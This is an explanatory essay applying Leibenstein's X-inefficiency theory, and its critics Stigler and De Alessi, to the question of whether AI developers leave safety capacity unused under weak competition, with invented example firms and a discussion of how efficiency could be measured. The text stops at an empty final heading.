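# X-inefficiency and safety effort at AI developers: whether unused safety capacity persists under weak competition, and how to measure it

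## What unused safety capacity means

X-inefficiency is the gap between what a firm produces and what it could produce with the same inputs and known methods, when that gap comes from low effort, weak motivation or poor management. The economist Harvey Leibenstein introduced the term in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966). He tied the size of the gap to competitive pressure, meaning the loss of customers, capital, staff or control that a firm suffers when it performs worse than its rivals. Economists normally assume that firms keep their costs as low as they can, so the article drew fierce criticism, which Perelman (2011) recounts in *Retrospectives*.

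One can ask Leibenstein's question about AI developers, the companies (also called labs) that train the most advanced AI models. Unused safety capacity means safety inputs, such as staff and computers, that a developer already pays for but that yield less safety than known methods would allow. The idea comes from economics, and its application to AI safety work is new and mostly untested. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how efficiently any AI developer turns safety spending into safety, so any conclusion drawn from other industries is an inference.

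### Inputs, outputs and the frontier

A producer turns inputs, such as labour, machines and materials, into outputs, such as wheat or steel. The efficiency frontier is the largest output that the best current methods can deliver from each bundle of inputs. Economists also define it as the lowest cost of producing each level of output. Coelli (1995), in *Recent Developments in Frontier Modelling and Efficiency Measurement*, contrasts the frontier with an ordinary regression line, which runs through the middle of the data and describes the average firm. A production frontier lies over the data and reflects the technology of the best firms, so less efficient firms fall beneath it.

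Technical efficiency is a score from 0 to 1 for how close a producer comes to the frontier. The economist Michael Farrell worked out the standard version in 1957, and Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004), in *Farrell's technical efficiency measurement*, gloss it as the avoidance of wasted resources. It is a ratio:

technical efficiency = inputs that best practice needs ÷ inputs that the firm uses

The ratio measures how far the firm could shrink all its inputs in the same proportion while keeping its output constant. One can also hold the inputs constant and divide actual output by the output that the frontier allows. The two versions agree when doubling every input doubles the output, and differ otherwise.

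A hypothetical developer, Alder, pays 100 safety engineers for work that the best-run team in the industry does with 70. Alder's technical efficiency is 70 ÷ 100, or 0.70. If the gap is due to effort, motivation or management, Alder has unused safety capacity equal to 30 engineers.

A firm can also waste money by combining its inputs in the wrong proportions. Economists use the term allocative efficiency for how well a firm avoids this waste. Suppose that Alder's engineers use 1,000 units of compute (processing power) where the best-run team uses 700, and that an engineer costs $1 million a year and a unit of compute $50,000. Alder then spends $150 million and the best-run team $105 million. Suppose also that 50 engineers with 800 units of compute could do the same work for $90 million. Alder's technical efficiency is still 0.70 (105 ÷ 150), and its allocative efficiency is 0.86 (90 ÷ 105).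 Multiplying the two gives an overall economic efficiency of 0.60, so Alder could do its current safety work for 60 percent of what it now spends.

Leibenstein used "allocative efficiency" more broadly, to mean how well an economy distributes resources across firms and industries when monopolies and tariffs distort prices. Estimates of allocative losses assume that each firm uses its inputs well, and Leibenstein objected that this assumption leaves out a loss that is often larger. In this broader sense, how many engineers work on safety is a question of allocative efficiency, while what they get done is a question of X-efficiency.

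X-inefficiency and technical inefficiency are nearly the same concept. Leibenstein explained in a dictionary entry, *X-Efficiency* (2008), that he chose the name because he thought the largest sources of waste inside organisations were not technical and no existing label covered them all. Keeping the terms apart helps with measurement. Technical efficiency is a score that an analyst computes from inputs and outputs, and X-inefficiency is one possible explanation for a low score. Alder's score of 0.70 could also result from bad luck, faulty data or an unusually hard set of problems.

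Because the definition refers to "known methods", only better use of existing methods reduces unused capacity. In Coelli's illustration, farm output can rise because someone invents a better plough, which moves the frontier, or because better-educated farmers use their existing ploughs more skilfully, which brings them closer to it. Similarly, a new technique for detecting deception in an AI model moves the frontier, while a team that finally runs a test its colleagues wrote a year ago moves closer to it. In practice, the two kinds of improvement are hard to tell apart. Leibenstein observed that much of what people know is vague, and that they work with a great deal of "intellectual slack" which outsiders can hardly observe. This problem is probably worse in AI safety than in a textile mill, because the field is young and many of its methods exist only as a colleague's half-finished code.

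### What counts as safety work at an AI developer

Safety inputs are the staff time, compute and money that a developer assigns to making its AI systems safer. They go to several kinds of work:

- Evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, often through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker.
- Alignment training adjusts a model so that it behaves as its developers intend.
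- Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings to find out how it arrives at its outputs.
- Monitoring looks for misuse and misbehaviour while a model is running.
- Security protects models and the developer's own systems from theft and sabotage.
- Incident response deals with failures once they have happened.

Published lists overlap with this one but divide the work differently. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), a taxonomy of safety programmes, has categories for evaluation and red-teaming, for information sharing and incident reporting, and for physical, cyber and insider-threat security. Anthropic's list includes testing by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, research on emergent risks, tests on policy topics that its usage rules cover, and testing before release. It credits this work to several teams, including Safeguards,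 Alignment Science and the Frontier Red Team. Even counting Anthropic's safety staff would therefore require deciding whom to include.

The boundary with capability research, which makes models more powerful, is harder to draw. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that outsiders can detect and quantify compute but have more trouble telling what sort of research it serves, and that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. People also disagree about which harms count. *Whose Safety?* (2026) observes that developers' safety frameworks define what safety means in policy, and examines 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, partly to see whether researchers describe harm to people in terms of safety or ethics. A developer that classifies its work on discrimination as safety will report more safety inputs than a rival that does the same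 work under another heading.

Some inputs are fairly easy for a company to record. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI systems take over AI research, rates researcher headcount and the distribution of compute as relatively straightforward metrics. But Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool", which the company can shift between paying customers, internal needs, and building and studying models. Managers decide safety's share of such a pool and can reverse that decision, and there may be no separate stock of safety machines to count.

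Safety output, the reduction in risk that safety inputs achieve, is much harder to measure. Analysts must usually use proxies such as the number of flaws a team finds and fixes, but forty trivial flaws may matter less than one serious one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs and separates safety effort, the share of compute that goes to safety, from safety yield, the protection that each unit of effort provides. A higher yield lowers the risk of catastrophe in every case the model covers, although racing labs offset 26 to 34 percent of the gain by moving faster. In these terms, X-inefficiency is a safety yield below the attainable one.

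Simple indicators tend to leave out all or part of one side of the ratio. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at safety's share of what developers publish, which measures volume and cannot show how much safety a developer got from a given budget. Counting safety papers per researcher would help only a little, because it omits compute. Coelli objects to measuring farmers' efficiency in tonnes of wheat per hectare for a similar reason. It ignores labour, machinery, fuel and fertiliser, and a manager who relies on it will overuse whatever it omits.

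### Four shortfalls that are easy to confuse

A developer that seems to an outsider to be doing too little for safety could be in any of four situations. Alder's is unused capacity, meaning that it has the engineers but isn't getting the work they should produce.

Birch, a second invented developer, has only 30 safety engineers. All of them are fully used and work as well as the best-run team, so Birch's technical efficiency is 1 and it has no X-inefficiency. It may still underinvest in safety, which means choosing fewer safety inputs than society would want, however well it uses them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual reason: companies have less incentive to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that fall on third parties. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) formally compares the level of safety investment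 that profit-seeking produces with the level that would be best for welfare, and neither work needs to assume that developers waste resources.

Alder is less efficient than Birch, but it does as much safety work as 70 well-run engineers, more than twice as much as Birch. An efficiency score therefore doesn't measure safety, and if the two companies' models were otherwise alike, ranking the developers by efficiency would put the more dangerous one first.

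Effort can also go to the wrong safety tasks. Imagine Cedar, whose 70 engineers work very competently and at full effort on refining tests for a risk that its models no longer pose, while nobody monitors the models that customers are using. Something like this may happen in reality. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers and found that corporate research increasingly concentrates on the stages before a model's release. This evidence is only suggestive, because companies may do later-stage work without publishing it and the right balance depends on where the risk lies. Cedar's score also depends heavily on how output is measured. An analyst who counts completed tests will give it a score near 1, while one who could measure the reduction in risk would give it a very low score.

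Elm, finally, has 100 safety engineers and needs 70 of them for its ordinary work. It keeps the other 30 free in case a model does something alarming. Economists and management scholars use the term organisational slack for resources beyond the minimum that a firm needs for its current output, whether the firm wastes them or holds them in reserve. Scholars have long disagreed about whether slack is good for a firm. *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1997) describes one camp that sees slack as a source of wasteful research spending and another that values it as room to experiment. On a quiet day Elm's score is 0.70, the same as Alder's. In an emergency, Elm's spare engineers would start work on the problem, while Alder's would be no more available than before.

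A real developer can have more than one of these problems. Alder might waste the work of 30 engineers and also employ too few. The practical reason to distinguish the four problems is that their remedies differ. Alder needs better management. If a regulator made it hire another 30 engineers and nothing else changed, they would add the work of 21, whereas managing the existing staff better would add the work of 30 at no extra payroll cost. Birch needs more resources, and telling it to manage better would achieve nothing. Cedar should reassign people, and Elm should perhaps be left alone.

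Prominent safety commitments and proposals set targets for inputs such as compute and money. Gan lists OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Such targets suit a company like Birch. At Alder, they would add some safety, but little for the resources used, and a company could meet them in full without anyone learning how much protection resulted.

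### How far the idea has been tried

Frontier methods do not require a market price for the output, so they could be applied to safety work. One such method, data envelopment analysis (DEA), uses linear programming to build the frontier from the best observed producers. The Australian Productivity Commission's *Data envelopment analysis* (1997) applied it to hospitals, prisons, police patrols and motor registries. The main alternative to DEA, stochastic frontier analysis (SFA), separates inefficiency from random noise by assuming a statistical distribution for each.

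The nearest application to AI is *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which uses a form of DEA to compare how efficiently 39 organisations use tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It does not study safety, and it had no output variable, which is the central quantity for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast a lab should advance, depends on the productivity of safety research and describes it as a number "that nobody knows".

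Alder's 0.70 was easy to compute because the example included the best-run team as a benchmark. Coelli points out that in practice nobody knows what a fully efficient firm could do, so analysts have to estimate it from the firms they can observe. With so few frontier AI developers, the estimate would depend heavily on one or two of them. If every developer had unused safety capacity, DEA would still give the best of them a score of 1.

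## The view that weak pressure leaves capacity unused

If firms minimised their costs, Alder would soon stop paying for 30 engineers' worth of work that it doesn't get. Leibenstein thought such waste was normal. His argument began with a calculation about monopoly that seemed unrelated to effort.

### A small triangle and a large gap

A monopolist charges more than the competitive price, so customers buy less. Some people who would gladly have paid what the product costs to make go without it, and the value they miss is the welfare loss from monopoly. On a supply-and-demand diagram this loss forms a triangle. Its area gives the formula:

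loss = ½ × price gap × fall in quantity × monopolies' share of national output

Leibenstein assumed that monopolies produce half of national output and charge 20 percent too much. He also assumed an elasticity of demand of 1.5, so each 1 percent rise in price cuts purchases by 1.5 percent. A 20 percent rise therefore cuts purchases by 30 percent, and the loss is ½ × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent of national output.

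He considered these assumed values enormous. Estimates at the time put monopoly prices only about 8 percent above competitive ones, which lowers the calculated loss to 0.24 percent. Arnold Harberger had estimated the actual loss in the United States at less than a tenth of 1 percent of income, and most studies of tariffs also found losses below 1 percent. The one large estimate, 9 to 15 percent for Chile, was based on deliberately extreme assumptions and personal impressions.

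Waste inside firms adds up faster than the deadweight-loss triangle because it raises the cost of every unit a firm makes, while the triangle counts only the units that customers forgo. If a third of industries were monopolies and their costs were only 0.3 percent higher than under competition, the waste would equal 0.1 percent of output, which matches a typical estimate of the triangle. Leibenstein thought managers could surely save more than 0.3 percent if forced to.

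For evidence he turned to the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency that had sent teams of advisers to factories in several countries. The economist Peter Kilby had compiled their results, and Leibenstein reprinted a selection, from which these cases come:

| Country and operation | Rise in productivity | Cut in labour cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Burma, moulding railway brake shoes | 100% | 50% |
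| Israel, orange picking | 91% | 47% |
| Israel, refrigerator assembly | 75% | 43% |
| Pakistan, textile bleaching | 59% | 37% |
| Thailand, locomotive maintenance | 44% | 31% |
| Malaya, furniture | 10% | 9% |
| Thailand, cigarettes | 5% | 5% |

The advisers mostly rearranged machines, reduced waste, changed how workers handled materials or tied pay to results. As far as Leibenstein could tell, they added no capital, yet unit costs often fell by more than 25 percent.

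He acknowledged that the comparison is weak, because the triangle estimates cover whole economies and the ILO figures cover a few factories, which may be unusual. The mission reports did not suggest that the advisers had sought out the worst cases, but he wrote that "Representativeness has not been established." A larger British study by J. Johnston has a similar problem. It covered 600 consulting jobs and found an average productivity gain of 53 percent, but firms that hire consultants probably have more to fix than other firms.

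The ILO table also does not record how much competition each factory faced, which is a more important gap for the question of competition. The table is good evidence that firms can get much more from the inputs they have, but it provides almost no evidence about why they had failed to.

### Why inputs do not fix output

In a textbook, a firm that buys a certain amount of labour and machinery gets a certain amount of output. Leibenstein gave four reasons why this is wrong:

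- Labour contracts are incomplete. They set the pay fairly precisely but leave much of the effort to custom, authority and the employee's own judgement.
- Firms cannot buy every input on an open market. Management knowledge is the main example, since an employer often can't tell how capable a manager is.
- Nobody fully knows how inputs turn into outputs. A firm knows roughly what its present methods yield, and has to experiment to learn what others would yield.
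- Competing firms depend on one another and are uncertain about the future, so they cooperate tacitly in some respects and copy each other's techniques.

He didn't include the point about copying in his concluding list, but it fits a model in the same article that explains how a whole industry can stay inefficient. Each firm in the model adjusts its own cost to the industry's average cost in the previous period, so it relaxes if the other firms' costs are high.

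Suppose, for example, that known methods would let every firm make a unit for $60, but each firm cuts its cost only to $40 plus half of last year's industry average. If the average starts at $100, it falls to $90 the next year, then to $85, and eventually levels off at $80. Every firm is then doing as well as its rivals and feels no pressure to improve, although each could save another $20 per unit.

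In Leibenstein's model, even an industry of many small firms can be wasteful. But he assumed the firms' reactions instead of deriving them from more basic principles, and he gave little reason why a newcomer that produced at $60 would not take over the market, so the model is more convincing where newcomers are rare.

### Ignorance or lack of motive

The simplest explanation of the ILO results is that the managers did not know how to reduce waste until the advisers showed them. If so, the earlier waste had little to do with motivation.

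The strongest reply is that managers at some firms in India and Pakistan had returned to the old, less efficient methods when mission members visited again a year or more later. These managers had seen the new methods work in their own plants. Others had kept a new technique in one part of a factory and never extended it to the rest, although they could easily have done so. Leibenstein (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that in the consultants' reports that prompted his theory, managers often heard of "apparently costless improvements" and never introduced them.

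The word "apparently" leaves room for doubt. A consultant may see no downside to a change that would bring a manager months of quarrels with the staff. George Stigler, the most prominent critic in Perelman's account, objected that what looks like waste may serve some other aim.

Leibenstein also cited American copper mines, using figures from the economist W. E. G. Salter. Electric locomotives, available from the mid-1920s, cut costs by 67 percent, but by 1940 fewer than a third of the locomotives in use were electric. This is weaker evidence than the return to old methods. A mine that already owned a working locomotive had to compare the old one's running costs with the full price of a new one, and many mines had little reason to buy equipment during the Depression.

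Leibenstein had even less evidence on competition itself. A study of investment in innovation found that over 40 percent of innovations were "passive", meaning that firms made them in response to direct pressure from competitors or the example of other firms. Leibenstein admitted that it was hard to find data on firms that fail to innovate because nobody presses them.

Some of his best examples suggest that managers mattered more than markets. Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years one had nearly twice the labour productivity of the other. The less productive one began to improve quickly under new management, with the same workers. The ILO advisers often blamed low productivity on senior managers who concentrated on commercial and financial affairs and treated running the factory as a minor task.

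### The quiet life and the force of habit

The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". His monopolist could earn more but prefers to take part of the gain as comfort. In Leibenstein's similar 1966 account, people under light pressure give up some output in return for less strain and better relations with their colleagues. As pressure rises, they have to give up more for the same comfort, so they take less of it.

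Leibenstein relied less on this kind of calculation in later work. Leibenstein (1975) made individual effort the basic variable, and described people's behaviour as a compromise between their internal standards and what they would do if nothing held them back. Sen (2006), in *Unlocking an organisation's potential*, explains that in this theory employees have to interpret their jobs because their contracts do not fully specify them. Each employee settles on an "effort position", which is a set of activities and the pace, quality and time devoted to them. People find this position by trial and error, and it then becomes a habit.

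Each position has what Leibenstein called an inert area, a range within which conditions can change without anyone changing what they do. Suppose an engineer at Alder spends an hour a day reading the records of model tests, and two hours would catch far more problems. A mild reminder from a manager changes nothing, because only pressure above some threshold makes the engineer reconsider the routine. A small increase in competition might therefore have no effect, and a study that found none would not refute the theory. Very strong pressure can backfire. Sen mentions that employees may stop cooperating, and Leibenstein thought that people under too much pressure become disoriented and make worse decisions.

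Habits also constrain groups. Whatever the other side does, each employee is better off doing the least work the firm will tolerate, and the firm is better off offering the lowest wages and worst conditions its employees will tolerate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both sides act this way, both end up worse off than if they had exchanged full effort for good treatment. Leibenstein thought that most firms avoid the worst outcome by developing conventions about how hard people work and how well the firm treats them. A convention usually falls between the worst outcome and the best, and its distance from the best is the firm's X-inefficiency. New employees adopt the convention, and their colleagues may punish those who break it.

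His example was two Ford factories, one in Britain and one in Germany, that had the same design, equipment and planned workforce and made the same car. The German plant produced 50 percent more cars with 22 percent less labour, or nearly twice as many cars per worker (1.50 ÷ 0.78 = 1.92). The example supports the idea of conventions quite well, but it gives less support to the claim about competition, because both plants belonged to the same company and made the same product.

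Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, puts the average efficiency score across many industries at about 0.8, but notes that later research has rarely tested these psychological causes. Researchers usually check whether firms moved closer to the efficiency frontier after competition increased.

### When competition makes managers work harder

Michael Jensen and William Meckling objected in 1976 that a dollar a manager wastes costs the owners a dollar, whether the firm is a monopoly or has fifty rivals. The owners of a monopoly should therefore be as keen to prevent waste as the owners of a competitive firm, so it is not obvious why competition should reduce it.

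One answer is that competition gives owners information. Holmstrom and Tirole (1987), in *The Theory of the Firm*, use a simple equation for what an owner sees:

result = manager's effort + luck shared by the whole industry + the firm's own luck

If a monopoly's profits fall by 10 percent, its owners cannot easily tell whether the manager was lazy or the market was bad. If they can see that similar firms lost 9 percent, they know that most of the fall was shared bad luck. They can then base the manager's pay on the difference and reward effort more accurately. Joseph Farrell's *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor* (1983) uses a numerical example to make the related point that a monopoly cannot set its top manager against others in a tournament, and that the resulting waste can be substantial.

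Competition can also reduce slack through prices, without anyone comparing managers. *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (Hart, 1983) models a market in which firms' costs tend to rise and fall together. Some firms maximise profit, while managers with other interests run the rest. One of these managers might have to deliver a profit of $10 per unit and be free to spend anything above that on an easier life. If the price is $100 and the lowest possible cost is $80, the manager can waste $10 per unit. If the lowest cost falls to $70 at this firm alone, the price stays at $100 and the manager can waste $20. But if it falls at every firm, the profit-maximising firms expand and push the price down to, say, $92, so the manager can waste only $12. In the model, competition therefore leaves less slack on average than a single badly managed monopoly does.

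The result depends on an odd assumption about managers. Holmstrom and Tirole point out that Hart's managers treat falling short of a subsistence income as a catastrophe and place no value on anything above it. In *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, Scharfstein (1988) assumed instead that higher pay motivates managers, and found that competition can make the incentive problem worse. He concluded that economists did not yet understand precisely how competition affects incentives.

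*Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (Schmidt, 1997) identified two opposing effects of competition on managers' effort. More competition makes a badly run firm more likely to close, so managers work harder to keep it alive. But competition also lowers profits, which can make effort less valuable to the owners. Suppose a bonus of $60,000 would persuade a manager to save $1 on every unit. The bonus is worth paying if the firm sells 100,000 units, but not if new rivals cut its sales to 50,000. In one of Schmidt's examples, effort rises as the first competitors enter a monopolist's market, then falls when competition becomes too intense.

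Competition may make managers' effort harder to judge. *Competition, managerial slack, and corporate governance* (Golan, Parlour and Rajan, 2015) models a market in which competition makes it harder to infer what a manager did from the firm's output, so owners have to pay more for the same effort. In the model, a firm's value can rise while slack increases, so a researcher who looked only at firm value could miss the slack.

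These models support Leibenstein's claim only under certain conditions. Competition tends to reduce slack when enough profit remains to make effort worth rewarding, and when competition either helps owners judge effort or means that poor work puts the firm's survival at risk. There are reasons to doubt that these conditions hold for safety work at an AI developer.

### The case applied to AI developers

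An AI developer can compete hard for customers and still face almost no pressure over how well its safety staff work. The most plausible version of the argument therefore treats the safety work as sheltered from competition, even if the company as a whole is not. This extension of Leibenstein's theory, which mostly concerned whole firms, is an inference. The ILO advisers' remark about managers who neglected the factory in favour of sales and finance is a partial precedent.

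The argument starts from the claim that safety output is hard to observe. This is established at least for rare and severe harms, where the quantity that matters is often a small probability. Suppose that good safety work holds the chance of a serious incident to 1 percent a year and poor work lets it rise to 2 percent. Over five years, a developer doing good work has a 95 percent chance of a clean record and one doing poor work has a 90 percent chance, so their records will usually look the same. Comparing rivals, which helps owners judge ordinary managers, would add little, because five developers doing poor work would together average only one such incident in ten years.

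Next, employment contracts cannot specify safety output. Economists have established that labour contracts are incomplete in general. The output of AI safety staff is hard to observe, which suggests that the problem is especially bad for them. A developer could pay a bonus for each flaw that a team finds, but the team would then have a reason to look for many trivial flaws. *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the same problem in schools, where critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things that the tests leave out, and that a fixed wage would be better.

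An engineer who splits the week between raising a model's test scores and looking for rare kinds of misbehaviour is in a similar position. Strong rewards for test scores would draw effort away from the search. If competition leads a developer to strengthen those rewards, it could increase X-inefficiency in safety work while reducing it elsewhere. Nobody has established that this happens at AI developers, but it follows naturally from the theory. A fixed salary would remove the distortion but leave the developer relying on the engineer's own motivation.

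The claim that customers rarely notice missing safety work is partly established. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explained that many of the resulting harms fall on third parties or appear late, so the people who pay for a model often have little reason to ask about them. Customers do notice some failures, such as leaked data or a model that refuses harmless requests, so one would expect less unused capacity in work that prevents them than in work on rare disasters. That prediction is also an inference, but researchers could in principle test it.

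Finally, a well-funded developer may be able to survive even if it does safety work badly. Sen writes that firms sheltered from intense competition can survive despite internal inefficiency. Mefford (2017), in *X-efficiency: economists and managers view it differently*, adds that barriers to entry, including the difficulty of raising finance, keep less efficient firms in business. Outside investors may not do much to correct the problem either. Holmstrom and Tirole report the argument that takeovers are expensive, so mismanagement has to be substantial before anyone will buy a company to fix it. If safety is a modest share of a developer's budget, even serious waste there might not be enough to prompt a takeover. This step remains an inference, because whether AI developers have this much shelter depends on their finances and rivals.

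Copying could make the problem last. A developer that judges its safety work by what its rivals do may feel satisfied at the equivalent of $80 when $60 is possible. Holmstrom and Tirole suspect that managers who expect to be compared with their competitors will choose similar activities, for fear of standing out. Developers might likewise run similar tests and neglect similar risks. This is speculative, but DEA could not detect the resulting shortfall because all the developers would share it.

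Even if each of these steps is right, a developer may not keep its unused capacity. Managers under pressure to save money might cut the safety budget, which would turn some of the waste into underinvestment without necessarily making the remaining staff more productive. If Alder dismissed half of its 100 engineers and its efficiency stayed at 0.70, it would get the work of 35 fully efficient engineers. Its managers would need to know where the waste was to remove only the waste, but they can't tell because output is hard to observe.

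A more serious objection comes from Leibenstein's own theory, in which effort depends on internal standards as well as outside pressure. Many people choose safety work because they worry about what AI could do, and they may work very hard even without competition. AI safety is also a young field, so its teams may have had little time to settle into fixed habits. Idle staff are therefore an unlikely form of waste, but poor management is harder to rule out. For example, one team may run a useful test that another never adopts, or a developer may drop a practice once outside evaluators have left.

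## The view that apparent waste serves other aims

Leibenstein compared what factories made with what they could have made, and treated much of the difference as waste. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, replied in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976) that this comparison left out some outputs and some inputs.

### What the observer did not count

In Stigler's view, people try to maximise utility (how well their choices satisfy their preferences) rather than output, and they get utility from leisure and good health as well as from pay. A worker who speeds up to make more shoes has less energy in the evening. Kowalski (2005), in *Krytyka neoklasycznej koncepcji efektywności ekonomicznej w ujęciu Harveya Leibensteina*, explains that Stigler saw this as a change in the mix of outputs, with no gain in efficiency.

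Inputs that nobody measured can also make a producer look wasteful. In Stigler's example, one farmer may be more productive than another because he knows more about farming. Knowledge takes time and money to acquire, so farmers who would need more of either, or who expect smaller returns, will sensibly acquire less. Stigler therefore gave each producer a separate frontier instead of a shared one, and claimed that "the producer is always at a production frontier" (quoted in Koskela, Ballard and Bølviken, 2023, *Waste*).

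Omitting an input can change Alder's score substantially. Alder spent $150 million on work that the best-run team did for $105 million, which gave it a score of 0.70. Suppose the best-run team owes its success to exceptional managers who cost $10 million a year more than Alder's, and the analyst left out this extra cost. The team's true cost is then $115 million, and Alder's score rises to 0.77 (115 ÷ 150). If the managers cost $45 million more, the gap between Alder and the best-run team would disappear.

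Mefford added a measure of management to a statistical model of factories on four continents, and found that it explained a large part of the differences in productivity. This result fits two views, since Stigler could call good management an input that earlier studies had missed, while Leibenstein counted poor management as a cause of waste. What a firm pays its managers helps to decide between them, because weak management is wasteful if the firm pays full price for it, but not if the firm saves money by hiring weaker managers.

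Stigler thought that once an analyst has counted everything, the only waste left is error, and that the concept of waste would not be useful until economists had a theory of error. Koskela and colleagues, who write about waste in construction, object that a firm can make the right decision and then carry it out badly. They also doubt that an analyst who sees only inputs and outputs can tell which input caused a poor result. Faulty products could come from the materials, the machines or the staff, and someone has to look inside the factory to find out.

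### The price of working harder

Putting a price on leisure can settle part of the dispute. Alder's 100 engineers cost $100 million a year, and 70 engineers could do their work at the best-run team's pace. If the engineers would accept that pace for 30 percent more pay, 70 of them would cost $91 million, so Alder would be wasting $9 million rather than $30 million. If they wanted 50 percent more, 70 would cost $105 million, so Alder would lose money by speeding them up, and the slower pace would be part of their compensation.

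Leibenstein (1980) quotes a case in *Microeconomics and the X-Efficiency Theory* that allows a similar calculation. Around 1920, Eleanor Dulles devised an incentive scheme for a New York hairnet factory whose owner never visited it. Workers who made 50 percent more hairnets could earn 30 to 40 percent more, and Dulles recalled that they became very interested in their work.

At those rates, the labour cost of a hairnet fell by 7 to 13 percent (1.40 ÷ 1.50 = 0.93 and 1.30 ÷ 1.50 = 0.87). An observer who ignored the extra effort would have concluded that the factory was wasting a third of its labour. Stigler's correction removes most of that apparent waste. Some of it was probably real, though, because the workers accepted the offer and the factory still paid less per hairnet. The evidence is one person's memory of her own scheme, and the calculation omits the cost of running the scheme and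 any loss of quality.

### Slack that nobody can profitably remove

De Alessi (1983), in *Property rights, transaction costs, and X-efficiency*, agreed with Leibenstein that textbook theory was incomplete, but wanted to repair it while keeping the assumption that people maximise. He added transaction costs and property rights to the theory. Transaction costs are the costs of finding information and of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing contracts. Property rights determine how much of the benefit or harm from a decision falls on the person who makes it.

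De Alessi (1982), in *On the Nature and Consequences of Private and Public Enterprises*, explains that a team member who slacks off gets all of the leisure but bears only a share of the loss. If five people split their earnings equally and one skips work worth $100, that person loses only $20. An owner can watch the team more closely, but sensible owners stop when another dollar of supervision saves less than a dollar. The remaining slack looks wasteful, but removing it would cost more than it saves.

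De Alessi explained Leibenstein's inert areas in the same way, arguing that people keep their old routines when the drawbacks of changing them would outweigh the benefits. Leibenstein's own wording makes this reading easy. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *X-inefficiency is an underrated idea* (2021) reprints, he describes people as choosing the mixture of carelessness and inner pressure they find most comfortable. This is hard to distinguish from maximising utility.

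In De Alessi's account, people value health, security, prestige and the welfare of others, among other things. A list this broad could account for almost any apparent waste, but the theory does predict that people choose less of whatever becomes more expensive. Kowalski reports that De Alessi applied this to monopoly and, like Leibenstein, expected costs to be lower under competition, because owners then give up more by taking an easy life.

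A study showing that costs fell after competition increased is therefore consistent with both theories, and most of the evidence is of this kind. Frantz (2012), in *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz*, counts 55 studies from 1987 to 1996 whose results are consistent with X-efficiency, and more than 100 from 1997 to 2011. He concedes that a committed critic can still explain them away.

De Alessi reported that city-owned electricity companies had higher operating costs than regulated private ones, were slower to adopt cost-cutting innovations and set prices that favoured voters over non-voters. He called public enterprises less efficient "by market standards", but added that this might be as it should be if they met the objectives politicians had set for them.

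### Leibenstein's answer, and what survives

In *X-Inefficiency Xists*, Leibenstein (1978) rejected ignorance and mistakes as explanations for the gap and kept to causes such as incomplete contracts. He accepted that some firms know more than others but, according to Kowalski, thought that they differ in their motivation to find things out.

Leibenstein's best argument was that a claim that people maximise something must be capable of being false. If an engineer who works hard is said to be maximising income, and one who does nothing is said to be maximising leisure, the claim fits every possible engineer and explains the behaviour of neither. He repeated the point in *Property Rights and X-Efficiency* (1983) against De Alessi, whose theory seemed to allow no one to be inefficient.

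Perelman judges that Stigler mostly won the rhetorical contest, although Leibenstein's response was well reasoned. Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, concludes that they largely talked at cross purposes because they could not agree on definitions. He is right about leisure, since whether to count a worker's ease as output is a choice that factory data cannot settle.

Even when both sides accept the same list of outputs, a factual question remains about whether the people involved could have moved to an arrangement they all preferred, after accounting for all the money, time and trouble of the move. At the hairnet factory, it seems they could have. We can't tell whether this was true of the managers in India and Pakistan who went back to their old methods without knowing how much time and trouble the new methods took. Stigler's objection is therefore a good reason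 to reduce most estimates of waste, but not to reduce them to zero.

### Safety teams that do other jobs

The objection is especially strong for AI developers, because an outsider can easily misread what a safety team is for. Nobody seems to have measured how these teams divide their time among purposes, so the following uses are inferences from how firms work in general.

Some safety work has value to the developer whether or not it makes a serious accident less likely. Testers who look for bad behaviour also find ordinary defects, such as a model that ignores instructions, and fixing these improves the product. Published safety research can reassure customers and politicians. Staff may also spend months writing documents that a law requires.

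Recruitment could matter even more. De Alessi noted that people who value taking part in an enterprise will accept less money from it. Suppose a respected safety group costs $10 million a year, and its presence lets the developer hire 500 other engineers for $30,000 a year less each than they would otherwise demand. The developer then saves $15 million a year in salaries, more than the group costs, even if none of the group's research reduces risk.

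If 20 of Alder's 100 safety engineers actually spent their time improving the product, an analyst could move them to the product budget, and Alder's efficiency at safety work would be 70 ÷ 80, or 0.88. Conversely, engineers who want to work on safety may describe it as product work to get it funded, which would make the developer's safety inputs look too small.

To shareholders, safety itself can be an aim other than profit. In De Alessi's terms, a founder who pays for more safety than customers want is giving up profit for something the founder values, as a monopolist does for an easy life. De Alessi expected people to choose less of such things when they had to give up more money for them. Competition that removes idleness could therefore remove some safety work too, and researchers who measured only profit would count both changes as efficiency gains.

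### The safety-usefulness tradeoff model

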